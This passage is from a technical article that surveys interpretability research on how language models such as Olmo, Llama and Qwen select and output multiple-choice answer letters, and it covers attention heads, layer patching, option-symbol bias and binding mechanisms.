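| Olmo-7B-SFT | 32 | Layer 21 | Letters appear at layer 23, one clearly leads at about 30 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | Layers 15 to 21 | Letters appear at layer 23, one clearly leads at about 32 |

The projection's weakness in lower layers might explain part of the delay. To check this, the researchers ran Colors without letters and let the model answer with the colour word. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the projection could decode likely words from layer 18, five layers before the letters appeared. In Olmo-7B-SFT, it could do so from layer 22, only one layer before the letters. The projection could therefore reveal words at layers where it did not yet reveal a letter, clearly in Llama but barely in Olmo.

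Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a few layers to turn gathered information into a higher score for a particular token. The head at layer 24 may write the letter in a form that later layers translate, or it may write something like "second option", and heads at layers 26 and 29 then look up the letter in the prompt, as Chinchilla's correct-letter heads appear to do. Either way, the projection would show a late rise.

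Evidence from another Llama model suggests that the form of the letter can also cause a delay. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) distinguishes a phase in which a model collects the valid options from one in which it reasons about them. To locate the change, the study uses a tuned lens, a variant of vocabulary projection with a trained correction for each layer, and finds the first layer at which A, B, C and D are the four top tokens. This layer matched the change of phase well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but came too late in Llama 3 8B on MMLU. In that model, three of the four letters reached the top four much earlier, and sometimes one of the letters in the top four was lower-case. A projection that tracks only the exact capital letters would miss this early stage.

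### What attention and the MLPs contribute

After layer 24, the model still has to make a letter more likely than every other token in its vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that in Olmo, attention separates the right letter from the other three, while the MLPs raise the scores of all four letters together.

The distinction is easy to miss in a plot of probabilities. In the following invented example, the token with the highest logit outside the four letters stays at 6 throughout, and all remaining tokens have negligible probability.

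| Step | Logit of A | Logit of B, C and D | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| An MLP adds 6 to all four letters | 9 | 7 | 69% | 9% |
| An attention head adds 3 to A | 12 | 7 | 98% | 0.7% |

The MLP raises the probability of A from 5% to 69% and widens its lead over B from about 4 to about 59 percentage points. But it doesn't affect the choice between them, because A's logit is still 2 above B's, and only the attention head changes that difference.

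The choice of measure may explain why the two versions of the study describe the MLPs differently. The 2024 version relied on probabilities. In Olmo-7B-SFT, it found large spikes in the outputs of both attention (layers 23, 30 and 31) and the MLPs (layers 28 and 30), and every component that promoted the letters also favoured one of them. The revised version reports logits as well as probabilities, but it also uses different models and four options, so the measure may be only part of the reason. Both versions give attention the main role, which is striking in Olmo-7B-SFT because an attention sublayer there has only about half as many parameters as an MLP (roughly 67 million versus 135 million).

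The result is hard to reconcile with Chinchilla, where most of the 13 MLPs among the top components favoured one or two letters. Some of the difference comes from the methods. The Chinchilla ranking gave a score of zero to components that raised all four letters equally, so Chinchilla may also have had such MLPs. But this can't explain why MLPs that favour particular letters were prominent in Chinchilla and not in Olmo.

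### A small number of heads

Few heads take part in the final stage. In the layers that matter, between one and four of the 32 heads promote the letters. Some have letter-specific roles, and the 2024 version describes these in most detail. In Olmo-7B-SFT on HellaSwag, 13 components favoured one letter over the other by more than one percentage point when the researchers projected their outputs into the vocabulary:

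| Number of components | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3 | Always favour A, less strongly when the model answers B |
| 4 | Always favour B, less strongly when the model answers A |
| 3 | Favour whichever letter the model gives |
| 3 | Active only when the model answers B, and weak even then |

The three components that follow the answer correspond to Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The seven with a fixed preference can also help the model choose if they push their letter harder when it is right. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit of A when A is right and 1 when B is right, while another adds 4 to the logit of B when B is right and 1 when A is right. Together they favour the right letter by 3. The measured changes in strength fit this pattern, although the researchers did not test whether the heads combine in this way.

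The list leaves out heads that work only through other heads, because vocabulary projection cannot detect them. Patching is also limited here because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, it largely treats components as independent.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, offers a broader check. It treats a model as a network of connections between components. It keeps some share of the connections, from 0.1% to all of them, and replaces what flows through the rest with activations from a prompt with a different answer. It then measures how closely this circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. The score is the average gap between the two, in either direction, over all circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect.

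| Model, multiple-choice task | Best method | Random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.74 |

Well-chosen circuits thus do far better than random ones of the same size. For example, the score would be 0.05 if circuits with fewer than 5% of the connections recovered nothing and all larger ones recovered everything. The scores support the claim that a small part of the network is enough. But in a large model, 5% of the connections is still a large number, so the scores don't show whether that part includes only a few heads per layer.

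### When Olmo learns to give a letter

Olmo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so Wiegreffe and colleagues could find out when the ability appears. They tested Olmo 0724 7B Base, the model before any instruction training, on Colors. Its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The final checkpoint is at about 652,000 steps, so the model learned the format between 12% and 15% of the way through training.

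Colors tests little besides the format, so the jump is easy to interpret. The 2024 version compared three checkpoints of a related model, Olmo v1.7 7B, and placed the change between 350 billion and one trillion training tokens. At 350 billion tokens, the model answered B on 99.5% of the questions in Colors. Its developers had included multiple-choice questions as 0.01% of the training data, so a very small share may be enough to produce the change. This fits the Chinchilla study's suggestion that such questions are rare in training data, though nobody in either study trained a matching model without them.

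After accuracy on Colors reached its ceiling, the logit gap between the right letter and the others kept growing. Accuracy depends only on which letter has the highest logit, so the sudden jump in accuracy could come from a fairly gradual change inside the network that changes the top letter on many similar questions at about the same time.

The 2024 version went further and described poorly performing models as unable to separate the letters. In the weak checkpoint, the scores for A and B stayed close together, especially from layer 29 onwards. This description is useful but explains little, since a model that cannot determine which letter to give will end up with similar scores for both. Later checkpoints that had mastered Colors still showed small gaps on datasets that were hard for them. A small gap on MMLU may therefore mean that the model has not identified the right content, even though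 it could give the matching letter if it had.

### Where the head at layer 24 gets its information

The study patches only the final position, so its results show at which layer the decisive information arrives there but not where the model formed it. As with Chinchilla's content gatherers, the head at layer 24 may select the option or only read a signal that earlier layers stored there. Either would produce the same switch at layer 24. Wong and colleagues find that the newline after an option often does carry a strong signal about whether that option is right.

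Tulchinskii and colleagues examined the link between the final position and these newlines directly in *Listening to the Wise Few*. They looked for what they call select-and-copy heads, which pick out the right option by its content and pass information about it on. For each head, they calculated a score for every option i:

QK-score(i) = q(final position) · k(newline after option i)

The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. The score leaves out rotary position embedding, a step in which many models rotate queries and keys so that distance affects how well they match. Without it, an option doesn't score higher for being closer to the end of the prompt.

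The researchers used 5% of each dataset to pick the best head and tested it on the rest. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue tests whether a model can choose a suitable reply in a conversation. Every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. The results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B show that a single head can do better than the whole model. The table also includes PriDe, a correction that estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content and removes that preference from its output.

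| Dataset | Model, no examples | Model with PriDe, no examples | Best head, no examples | Model, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% |

Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that the model's middle layers already contain the answer, but that the model has not learned to pass it on to the last layer. In their results for this model, however, PriDe recovers about as much accuracy as the best head by changing only the output scores. This suggests that most of the information did reach the output, where a preference for certain letters outweighed it. Their interpretation fits Llama 2 7B better. On MMLU without examples, its best head reached 33.6%, compared with 26.7% for the model itself, and PriDe lowered the model's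 accuracy to 15.5%.

The most reliable heads in Llama 3.1 8B are in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and four of them beat the model's own answers on all four datasets. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best heads on a simple word-matching task are in layers 16 to 22 of 28. That range includes two of the three layers that Wiegreffe and colleagues single out (20, 22 and 23), so the two studies may have found parts of the same process in Qwen.

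The score for "select-and-copy" heads uses only queries and keys, not values, so it can't show what a head copies. A head that scores well might pass on the letter, the content or the option's place in the list. These heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct-letter heads in where they attend.

There are also heads that attend to the letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the letter tokens were almost useless for the score without worked examples, but with five examples they worked well for certain heads. The researchers suspect that there are several kinds of select-and-copy heads. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, has four "copy" heads whose attention concentrates on one option's symbol. The study selected these heads by how sharply they focus on a symbol, whether or not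 that symbol was the right one.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether a model depends on its select-and-copy heads by setting the output of all heads with an above-chance score to zero. Accuracy in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to chance, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it less. Accuracy also fell substantially in the Instruct version and in a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning, but in some cases removing random heads lowered it about as much. The researchers suggest that other heads take part in the decision after fine-tuning. The causal evidence is thus strongest for a base model, but the three models that Wiegreffe and colleagues patched are all fine-tuned.

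## Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols

Patching on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether the final position represents "B" or "second option". Changing the symbols separates the two. If the corn item lists Q yellow, Z grey, R blue and X pink, the right content is still at the top of the list, but the correct output is now Q. The model can find yellow as before and only has to change the step from yellow to its symbol. Lieberum and colleagues used such changes to test what Chinchilla's correct-letter heads encode, and Wiegreffe and colleagues used them to find the layer at which the new symbol appears in open models.

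### Unusual letters in Olmo and Qwen

The researchers tried Q/Z/R/X, O/E/B/P and 1/2/3/4, using the same symbols in each prompt's three worked examples as in the test question. On Colors, most of the models they tested handled both Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4, although lists marked Q, Z, R, X must be very rare in training data.

When the options are labeled Q/Z/R/X, vocabulary projection at the final position in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gives noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these letters is in the list and the model has already read three examples with the new symbols. On HellaSwag questions that the models answered correctly, the probability then switches abruptly to the printed symbols, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this switch for Olmo and Qwen but not for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also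 doesn't occur with 1/2/3/4, where the probabilities of A to D stay negligible throughout, perhaps because numbers are common list markers themselves.

Patching gives the same result in Olmo. Activations from a prompt with unusual letters promote the new symbol decisively only from layer 29, five layers later than in the experiments with A to D. The researchers suggest that such late decisions could explain why some models do badly with unusual formats. But their evidence comes only from correct answers. A more direct check would be to take questions that a model gets right with A to D but wrong with Q/Z/R/X, and see whether it still favors the familiar letters in the layers near the output.

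Which familiar letter rises first also matters. If Z is correct and B leads in the early stage, the model has probably turned "second option" into its usual letter and corrects this later. If A leads whichever option is correct, the model favours A in general. The paper describes the early rise for the four letters as a group, so either explanation is possible. A general preference is plausible in Qwen, which favours A fairly strongly at layer 20 even on ordinary prompts. The set O/E/B/P could help distinguish the two explanations, because B labels its third option. An early rise of B when E, the second option, is correct would suggest a default based on position.

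### The patch from letters to numbers

Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched activations from prompts with A/B/C/D into prompts with 1/2/3/4, keeping the correct option in the same place. On the corn item, yellow would be first in both runs, so the model would answer A in one and 1 in the other. They would then copy the vector at the final position in the run with letters into the run with numbers.

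In Olmo, this patch identifies layer 29 as a key layer, while the earlier patch, which moved the right option but kept the letters, identified layer 24. The researchers suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option, and layer 29 the token at that position. If so, the vectors from both runs would encode "first option" after layer 24, so swapping them would change nothing, and later layers would still read 1 from the list. After layer 29, the saved vector would encode A itself, and the model would output A.

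This counts against the simplest account of layer 24, in which its one important head copies the finished letter to the final position. If the head did this, a patch just after that layer would bring A into the run with numbers. But the head could still copy the letter if layer 29 reads the symbol from the list again and overrides that copy. Wong and colleagues reassign the letters and use probes in other models, and they also find that position becomes readable before the symbol.

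Layer 29 also raises the score of the correct letter on ordinary prompts, so it may look up the printed symbol every time. When the options are labeled A to D, the result of that lookup would match the familiar letter, so no switch from the letter to the printed symbol would be visible.

To test the explanation, the two prompts must differ in both the position of the right option and the symbols. Suppose yellow is third in the run with letters (C) and first in the run with numbers (1), and the patch again goes from letters to numbers. The possible contents of the patched vector now predict different outputs:

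| What the patched vector determines | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer yet | 1 |
| The position of the right option | 3 |
| The symbol itself | C |

If the researchers' explanation is right, the output should be 1 for patches before layer 24, 3 for patches after layers 24 to 28, and C from layer 29 on. *MIB* uses this kind of contrast in its multiple-choice tests.

### The cost of Roman numerals

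Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, measured how much the choice of symbols changes accuracy. They tested five models on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark with one part for middle school and one for high school. Besides letters and numbers, they used Roman numerals and the labels x1 to x4, which are common in mathematics. The differences were largest on the middle school part of RACE:

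| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9% | 26.0% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.2% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.8% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

Across all models and datasets, changing the symbols shifted accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average and by up to 25.9. Yang and colleagues call this option symbol bias, but most of it comes from the Roman numerals. The term is rather broad for Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, whose accuracy differs by less than two points between A–D and 1–4 on every dataset. Adding a worked example to the prompt didn't remove the bias. It raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the middle school questions to 54.3% with letters, but only to 30.1% with Roman numerals.

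The researchers suggest that a model may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". Tokenisation could also play a part, since their prompts put every symbol in brackets. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* reports that some tokenisers merge a symbol with its bracket, so that "(A" becomes a single token. For LLaVA-1.5, a model that also processes images, accuracy was about 43% lower on average when prompts contained such merged tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 did no worse. If a tokeniser merges the bracket with some symbols but not others, a comparison between symbol sets also compares merged tokens with separate ones.

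### Measuring the effect of each head

To find the heads behind the differences, Yang and colleagues ran each question with two symbol sets and called one run the reference and the other the corrupted run. They left out x1 to x4, because these labels take two tokens each. Then they put one head's output from the corrupted run into the reference run, kept the other activations at their reference values, and calculated

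causal effect = (patched − reference) / (reference − corrupted)

where each term is a logit of the correct answer. As an invented example, suppose this logit is 12 in the reference run, 2 in the corrupted run and 11.5 after the patch. The head's effect is then −0.05, which means that it alone accounts for 5% of the drop. The researchers averaged the effect over many pairs of prompts and counted heads beyond −0.04 as key heads.

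In Llama 2 7B, only a few heads passed this threshold, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25. The two strongest were L18 H31 and L24 H29. At the end of the prompt, both attend mostly to the four option symbols, and L18 H31 clearly attends most to the symbol the model predicts. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also had few key heads, again in the middle and later layers. Heads with weaker effects, such as L12 H26 and L29 H15 in Llama 2 7B, spread their attention over the question and the content of the options.

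Yang and colleagues conclude that the key heads cause the bias by attending too much to the symbols, but the measurement doesn't establish this. If a model with perfect symbol binding answered A in one run and i in the other, patching any head that copies the printed symbol would change the logit of A. That head would therefore have a strong causal effect, even though the model has no bias. L18 H31 looks much like one of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, so the method may have found part of the normal binding mechanism. The design also makes heads that attend to content look unimportant, because the content is the same in both runs and a head that works by influencing other heads has little effect when those heads stay fixed.

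### What the correction changed

Intervening on the heads gives better evidence. In Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues first set the outputs of the 32 heads with the strongest effects to zero. They then tried a correction that assumes each head's output is the sum of a bias and a part that depends on the answer. Averaged over many questions with different symbols, the second part should roughly cancel out, so the mean output serves as an estimate of the bias. They calculated the mean from 1,000 questions and changed each output to

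new output = output + α · w · (output − mean)

where w is a weight that depends on the head's causal effect and α sets the overall strength (they used 20). The formula leaves the mean in place and strengthens whatever differs from it, so the correction drowns out the assumed bias instead of removing it.

| Dataset | Symbols | Unchanged | 32 heads set to zero | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A–D | 36.5% | 34.5% | 38.1% |
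| MMLU | i–iv | 25.5% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| RACE, middle school | A–D | 46.9% | 43.7% | 49.0% |
| RACE, middle school | i–iv | 26.0% | 35.8% | 39.3% |
| RACE, high school | A–D | 39.4% | 40.8% | 40.6% |
| RACE, high school | i–iv | 27.2% | 31.6% | 32.5% |

The correction raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points with Roman numerals and by 1 to 2 points with A to D. With the other two symbol sets, the change ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst symbol sets shrank from 13.6 to 3.7 points, but on the high school questions it shrank only from 14 to 10.2.

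Most of the gain with Roman numerals remained when the researchers gave all 32 heads the same weight, so the exact causal effects matter little. They did not apply the correction to 32 random heads, which would have shown whether the choice of heads matters. They tested the correction in detail only on Llama 2 7B, a weak model for this purpose that answers barely more than a third of MMLU questions correctly with ordinary letters.

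The most informative result is that setting these heads to zero raises accuracy with Roman numerals from 26% to 36%. Removing components can't give a model an ability it lacks, so the rest of the network must already have had some information about which numeral was right, and the heads were preventing the model from using it.

### A default to familiar letters or a preference for certain tokens

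Two explanations could account for these results. The model may first bind the chosen option to A, B, C or D and then replace that letter with the printed symbol. Alternatively, binding may work normally, while a separate preference raises the scores of certain tokens regardless of what the options contain.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, put the second idea into a formula. They developed PriDe, the correction for letter preferences, which assumes

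P(symbol) ∝ preference for the symbol × belief in the content beside it

Suppose the model's preference is 0.7 for i and 0.1 for each other numeral. Its belief is 0.2 for the first option and 0.6 for the second, which is the right one. Multiplying preference by belief gives 0.14 for i and 0.06 for ii, so the model answers i although it has identified the right content and its numeral. Dividing each product by the preference for its numeral recovers the beliefs, and the answer becomes ii.

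Such preferences do exist. Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU varied with the letter of the right option. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, for example to B/D/A/C, so that a letter no longer indicated a position. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the content. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to prefer certain letters mainly for the letters themselves, not their positions, although in several other models much of the preference remained without letters. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. The researchers attributed this drop to a less natural prompt, but it would also be expected if binding relies on the usual order of the letters.

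Small models seem to favour labels that are also common words. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that small models tend to choose A in surveys, even when the order of the choices and their labels are random. When I replaced B as a label, they favoured I, which starts English sentences even more often than A. But familiarity can't be the only cause, because in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), models still favoured some options when the symbols were rare tokens with no natural order, and shuffling these symbols changed the bias unpredictably.

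A preference for "i" would explain Llama 2 7B's results well, since its scores with Roman numerals (25.5% to 27.2%) are close to those of a model that always answers "i". Counting how often it gives each numeral would test this. If nearly all its answers are "i", and dividing out that preference restores accuracy, the link between content and symbol was mostly intact. If the answers are spread evenly over the four numerals, the link has failed.

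Preferences of this kind explain only part of the inconsistency in models' answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave 41 models each question in every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once beside each letter. They measured separately how often the chosen content changed and how unevenly the changing answers were spread across the letters. Dividing out the letter preference spread the answers more evenly but removed almost none of the changes. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order removed about a third. The changes were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities, so many of them may come from uncertainty about the content. Ok and colleagues always kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their "letter preference" may partly be a preference for early or late positions.

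The lookup could also work less well for some symbols, without any default letter or fixed preference. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measured how clearly certain heads favour one symbol over the next when attending to the options. On a visual benchmark, V*Bench, the ranking of the symbol sets by this margin matched their ranking by accuracy:

| Symbols | Attention margin | Accuracy |
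|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Capital letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

A correlation over five symbol sets can't show that the attention causes the accuracy. But the Greek names did better than numbers despite being much rarer as option symbols, so frequency in training doesn't fully determine how well a symbol works. Chinchilla's attention heads also matched queries to keys less strongly when the letters were unusual.

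In Olmo, the patch from letters to numbers takes effect at layer 29, while moving the correct option takes effect at layer 24. This difference suggests that binding takes at least two steps, with the printed symbol arriving late. A fixed preference for common letters can't explain the difference, but it could explain why A to D appear early on a prompt with Q/Z/R/X. Those early letters could also be part of the binding process.

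## Tests of whether models pass on a list position or a letter

If the printed letter appears only in Olmo's late layers, the earlier layers must represent the answer in some other form. The main candidate is an ordering index, the option's position in the list, which the model would convert to the letter only near the output. Alternatively, the model could pass on the letter itself as soon as it finds the right content.

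Much of the evidence for such an index is still about names and their attributes, and it may not hold for lettered options.

### Shared tags for names and countries

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand. The correct answer to a question about Bob's city is Bangkok. Nothing in the model's weights links Bob with Thailand, so it has to create the link while reading. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" would both carry tag 1, and "Bob" and "Thailand" tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with tag 2.

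They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. In one experiment, they ran the model on a second text with different names and countries and saved the activations at the first country. They then replaced the activations at "France" in the first text with these and left the rest unchanged. If the new country was Japan, the model placed Alice in Tokyo, while Bob stayed in Bangkok. The activations from the second text must therefore have contained something the model could match to Alice, although Alice did not appear in that text.

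The model could have been using a country's location in the prompt to match it to a name. LLaMA models apply rotary position embedding separately in every layer, so researchers can change a token's apparent location without changing its vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent locations of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Swapping the apparent locations of the countries had a small effect, but it was part of a gradual trend that favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which name it was paired with.

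The researchers then tested the tags directly. They assumed that the vector at a country is a sum,

vector(country c in pair k) = f(c) + b(k)

where f(c) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. They estimated b(2) − b(1) by averaging the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the tags, so that Alice gets Thailand and Bob gets France. They did the same with the names.

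| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first name | Accuracy for the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because applying the intervention twice would not have brought accuracy back to normal if it had merely damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

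Binding IDs seem to follow the order of the items, although any tag would do if it were the same within a pair and different between pairs. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a text that lists all the names first and then all the countries. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors. In that text, the first name and the first country are not next to each other, so what they share is their place in their respective lists.

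In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for a representation of this order. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, a low-dimensional subspace (a small set of directions in the residual stream) encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear and influences which of them the model binds together. In plots of this subspace, the first item behaved differently from the others. This study, too, is about entities and attributes rather than options and letters.

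### Letters stored with the option content

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism for lettered options. They prompted the model to classify a film review and listed the options before the review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive". The model therefore had to link the letters with their contents before it could determine which option was right. LLaMA 30B could not do this task, so the researchers used Tulu 13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

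Feng and Steinhardt ran Tulu on the same list with the two letters exchanged and copied activations from the ends of that list's lines into the original run. "Negative" comes first in both lists, so a tag for its position should be the same in both. If the model relied on such tags, copying the end of "Negative" should change nothing. But copying only the last part of each option's word and the whitespace after it switched the model almost completely to the other assignment of letters. These tokens are identical in both runs, so their activations must carry information from the letter before them. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, meaning that the end of an option holds both its content and its letter, and the model takes the letter from there.

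This is evidence against a lookup at the letter tokens. If Tulu had determined that the answer was the first option and then retrieved the letter from the token at the start of that line, it would have kept answering with the original letter. But the experiment is in an appendix and covers one model, two options and an unusual order, with the question at the end. In that order, the model must store every link for later use. Usually the question comes first, so the model can use it while processing the options and may process them differently. Still, the result shows that a mechanism found with names and countries can't be assumed to apply to letters.

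### Prompts on which position and letter predict different answers

*MIB* tests whether models pass on a list position, using options lettered in the usual order. The benchmark examines whether a model's activations behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first works out the position of the right option from the prompt, then uses this position to retrieve the letter. The researchers are testing the second step, so they leave open how the model finds the position.

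One of their prompts says that salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour, with the options A grey, B black, C white and D pink, so the model should answer D. The researchers patch in activations from a second prompt, which moves "pink" to third place, replaces the letters with random ones such as E, Z, F and L, or does both. The table shows what the model should answer after the patch, depending on what the patch carries over.

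| Second prompt | Position carried over | Letter carried over | Nothing carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink third, letters A to D | C | C | D |
| Pink fourth, letters E, Z, F, L | D | L | D |
| Pink third, letters E, Z, F, L | C | F | D |

In the last row, the predicted answer is different for each of the three possibilities. If the model passes on the letter, the prediction is F, which doesn't appear in the prompt the model is now reading.

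The score is the share of patches that produce the predicted letter, averaged over the three kinds of second prompt. When the prediction is based on position, a patch that does nothing scores 33%, because it leaves the answer at D, which is the predicted letter in the second row. A patch that carries over only the letter also scores 33%, because it produces the predicted letter in the first row. Only position scores well above a third are therefore evidence that the activations represent a position. When the prediction is based on the letter, a patch that does nothing scores zero.

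### Scores for position and letter

The researchers patched the residual stream in each layer at two places, the final position and the letter token of the right option, and used whichever gave the higher score. In the simplest method, they replaced the whole vector. The most successful method, distributed alignment search (DAS), replaces only part of it:

h′ = h₁ + QQᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the vector from the original prompt, h₂ is the vector from the second prompt, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions. Training adjusts these directions until the patch produces the predicted answers. The researchers allowed 16 directions for the position and, for the letter, half as many directions as the vector has dimensions. They tested three models on an extended version of Colors and two of these models on easy school science questions. The table gives the score for the best layer, with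 the average over all layers in brackets.

| Questions and model | Position, whole vector | Position, DAS | Letter, whole vector | Letter, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, Gemma 2 2B | 77% (44%) | 93% (77%) | 100% (61%) | 97% (95%) |
| Colors, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% (46%) | 91% (77%) | 100% (77%) | 100% (94%) |
| Colors, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% (49%) | 100% (78%) | 99% (35%) | 95% (86%) |
| Science, Gemma 2 2B | 74% (43%) | 88% (76%) | 100% (63%) | 94% (88%) |
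| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | 72% (47%) | 84% (74%) | 100% (68%) | 99% (88%) |

I read the 99% for position in Qwen as the strongest result.

In at least one layer, the whole vector determines the option's place in the list but not its letter, which the model then supplies from the original prompt. This result doesn't depend on trained directions. Patching from letters to numbers suggested the same for the layers between 24 and 29 in Olmo. No layer in Gemma or Llama separates position from letter as cleanly. Llama's 68% on Colors is only about halfway between the floor and a perfect score. The researchers attribute the whole vector's poor average to position and letter being mixed in the same features, which DAS can separate.

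The benchmark's arithmetic test suggests that DAS does not find support for every algorithm, even though it trains its directions to produce the predicted answers. The researchers used DAS to look for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and the best layer reached only 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. They consider Gemma's result no better than chance and Llama's a faint sign of success.

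The high scores for the letter need a different interpretation. In the last layer, patching the whole vector at the final position always carries the letter over. In the lowest layers, the final position has no information about the options yet, so a high score must come from patching the letter token, which is almost the same as changing D to F in the prompt. This shows that the answer depends on the letter in the prompt, since a model that always turned "fourth" into D would still answer D. It doesn't show that the model has chosen a letter early.

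The position scores alone cannot rule out such a habit. In the benchmark's examples, the patched prompt always uses the letters A to D, so "third" leads to C whether the model uses the list or relies on the usual order. Patching in the other direction, from a prompt with the letters A to D into one with E, Z, F and L, would separate these explanations. If the patch carries "third", a model that uses the list should answer F.

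The researchers also excluded questions that a model got wrong in either prompt. This matters most for Qwen, which answered every ordinary Colors question correctly but only 52% of those with random letters, compared with 70% for Gemma and 90% for Llama. The public test set has just 50 questions, so Qwen's near-perfect position score may be based on about half of them. All three models scored at least 94% with the numbers 1 to 4. If a model only had to find the position and copy the symbol there, random letters should be no harder than numbers. Either these models sometimes fail to work out the position when the letters are unusual, or the step from position to symbol works less well for some symbols.

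### From the letter token to the final position

In Gemma's middle layers, *MIB* uses DAS to locate the position information first at the letter token of the right option and then at the final position. Wong and colleagues contrast this with Chinchilla's content gatherers, which attend to the end of the right option's content. The two findings are compatible, because *MIB* patched only the letter token and the final position and so could not have detected position information at the content or the closing newline.

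This result only requires the letter token to represent its own place in the list, because the researchers used their knowledge of the answer to pick out the right option's letter. In the salmon example, the model could store the tag "fourth" at D, copy it to "pink", and then retrieve it from "pink" at the final position. If the researchers replaced the tag at D with "third" before the model copied it, the final position would receive "third" and the model would answer C. The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses this route.

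Direct binding could also be part of such a route. After working out that the answer is the third option, the model might read the letter from the end of that option, where the content and the letter are stored together, instead of from the letter token. Tulu's behaviour would then show where the model reads the letter, and the benchmark's position scores would show how it finds that place. No experiment has yet combined the two interventions in one model.

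### Position in longer lists

Position may identify an option less reliably in a longer list than in a list of four. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve bound entities in ten binding tasks. It found that position works well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but becomes diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models combine position with two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal. The lexical mechanism finds an entity through the item bound to it, and the reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the entity.

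A sharper signal helps because it reduces the attention that goes to neighbouring items. Suppose an attention head has to select the sixth of ten items. Its position signal gives the sixth item a score of 5, the fifth and seventh 4.5 each, and the rest scores low enough to ignore. After the softmax, the sixth item receives only 45% of the attention and each neighbour 27%. If a second mechanism adds 3 to the sixth item's score, its share rises to 94%.

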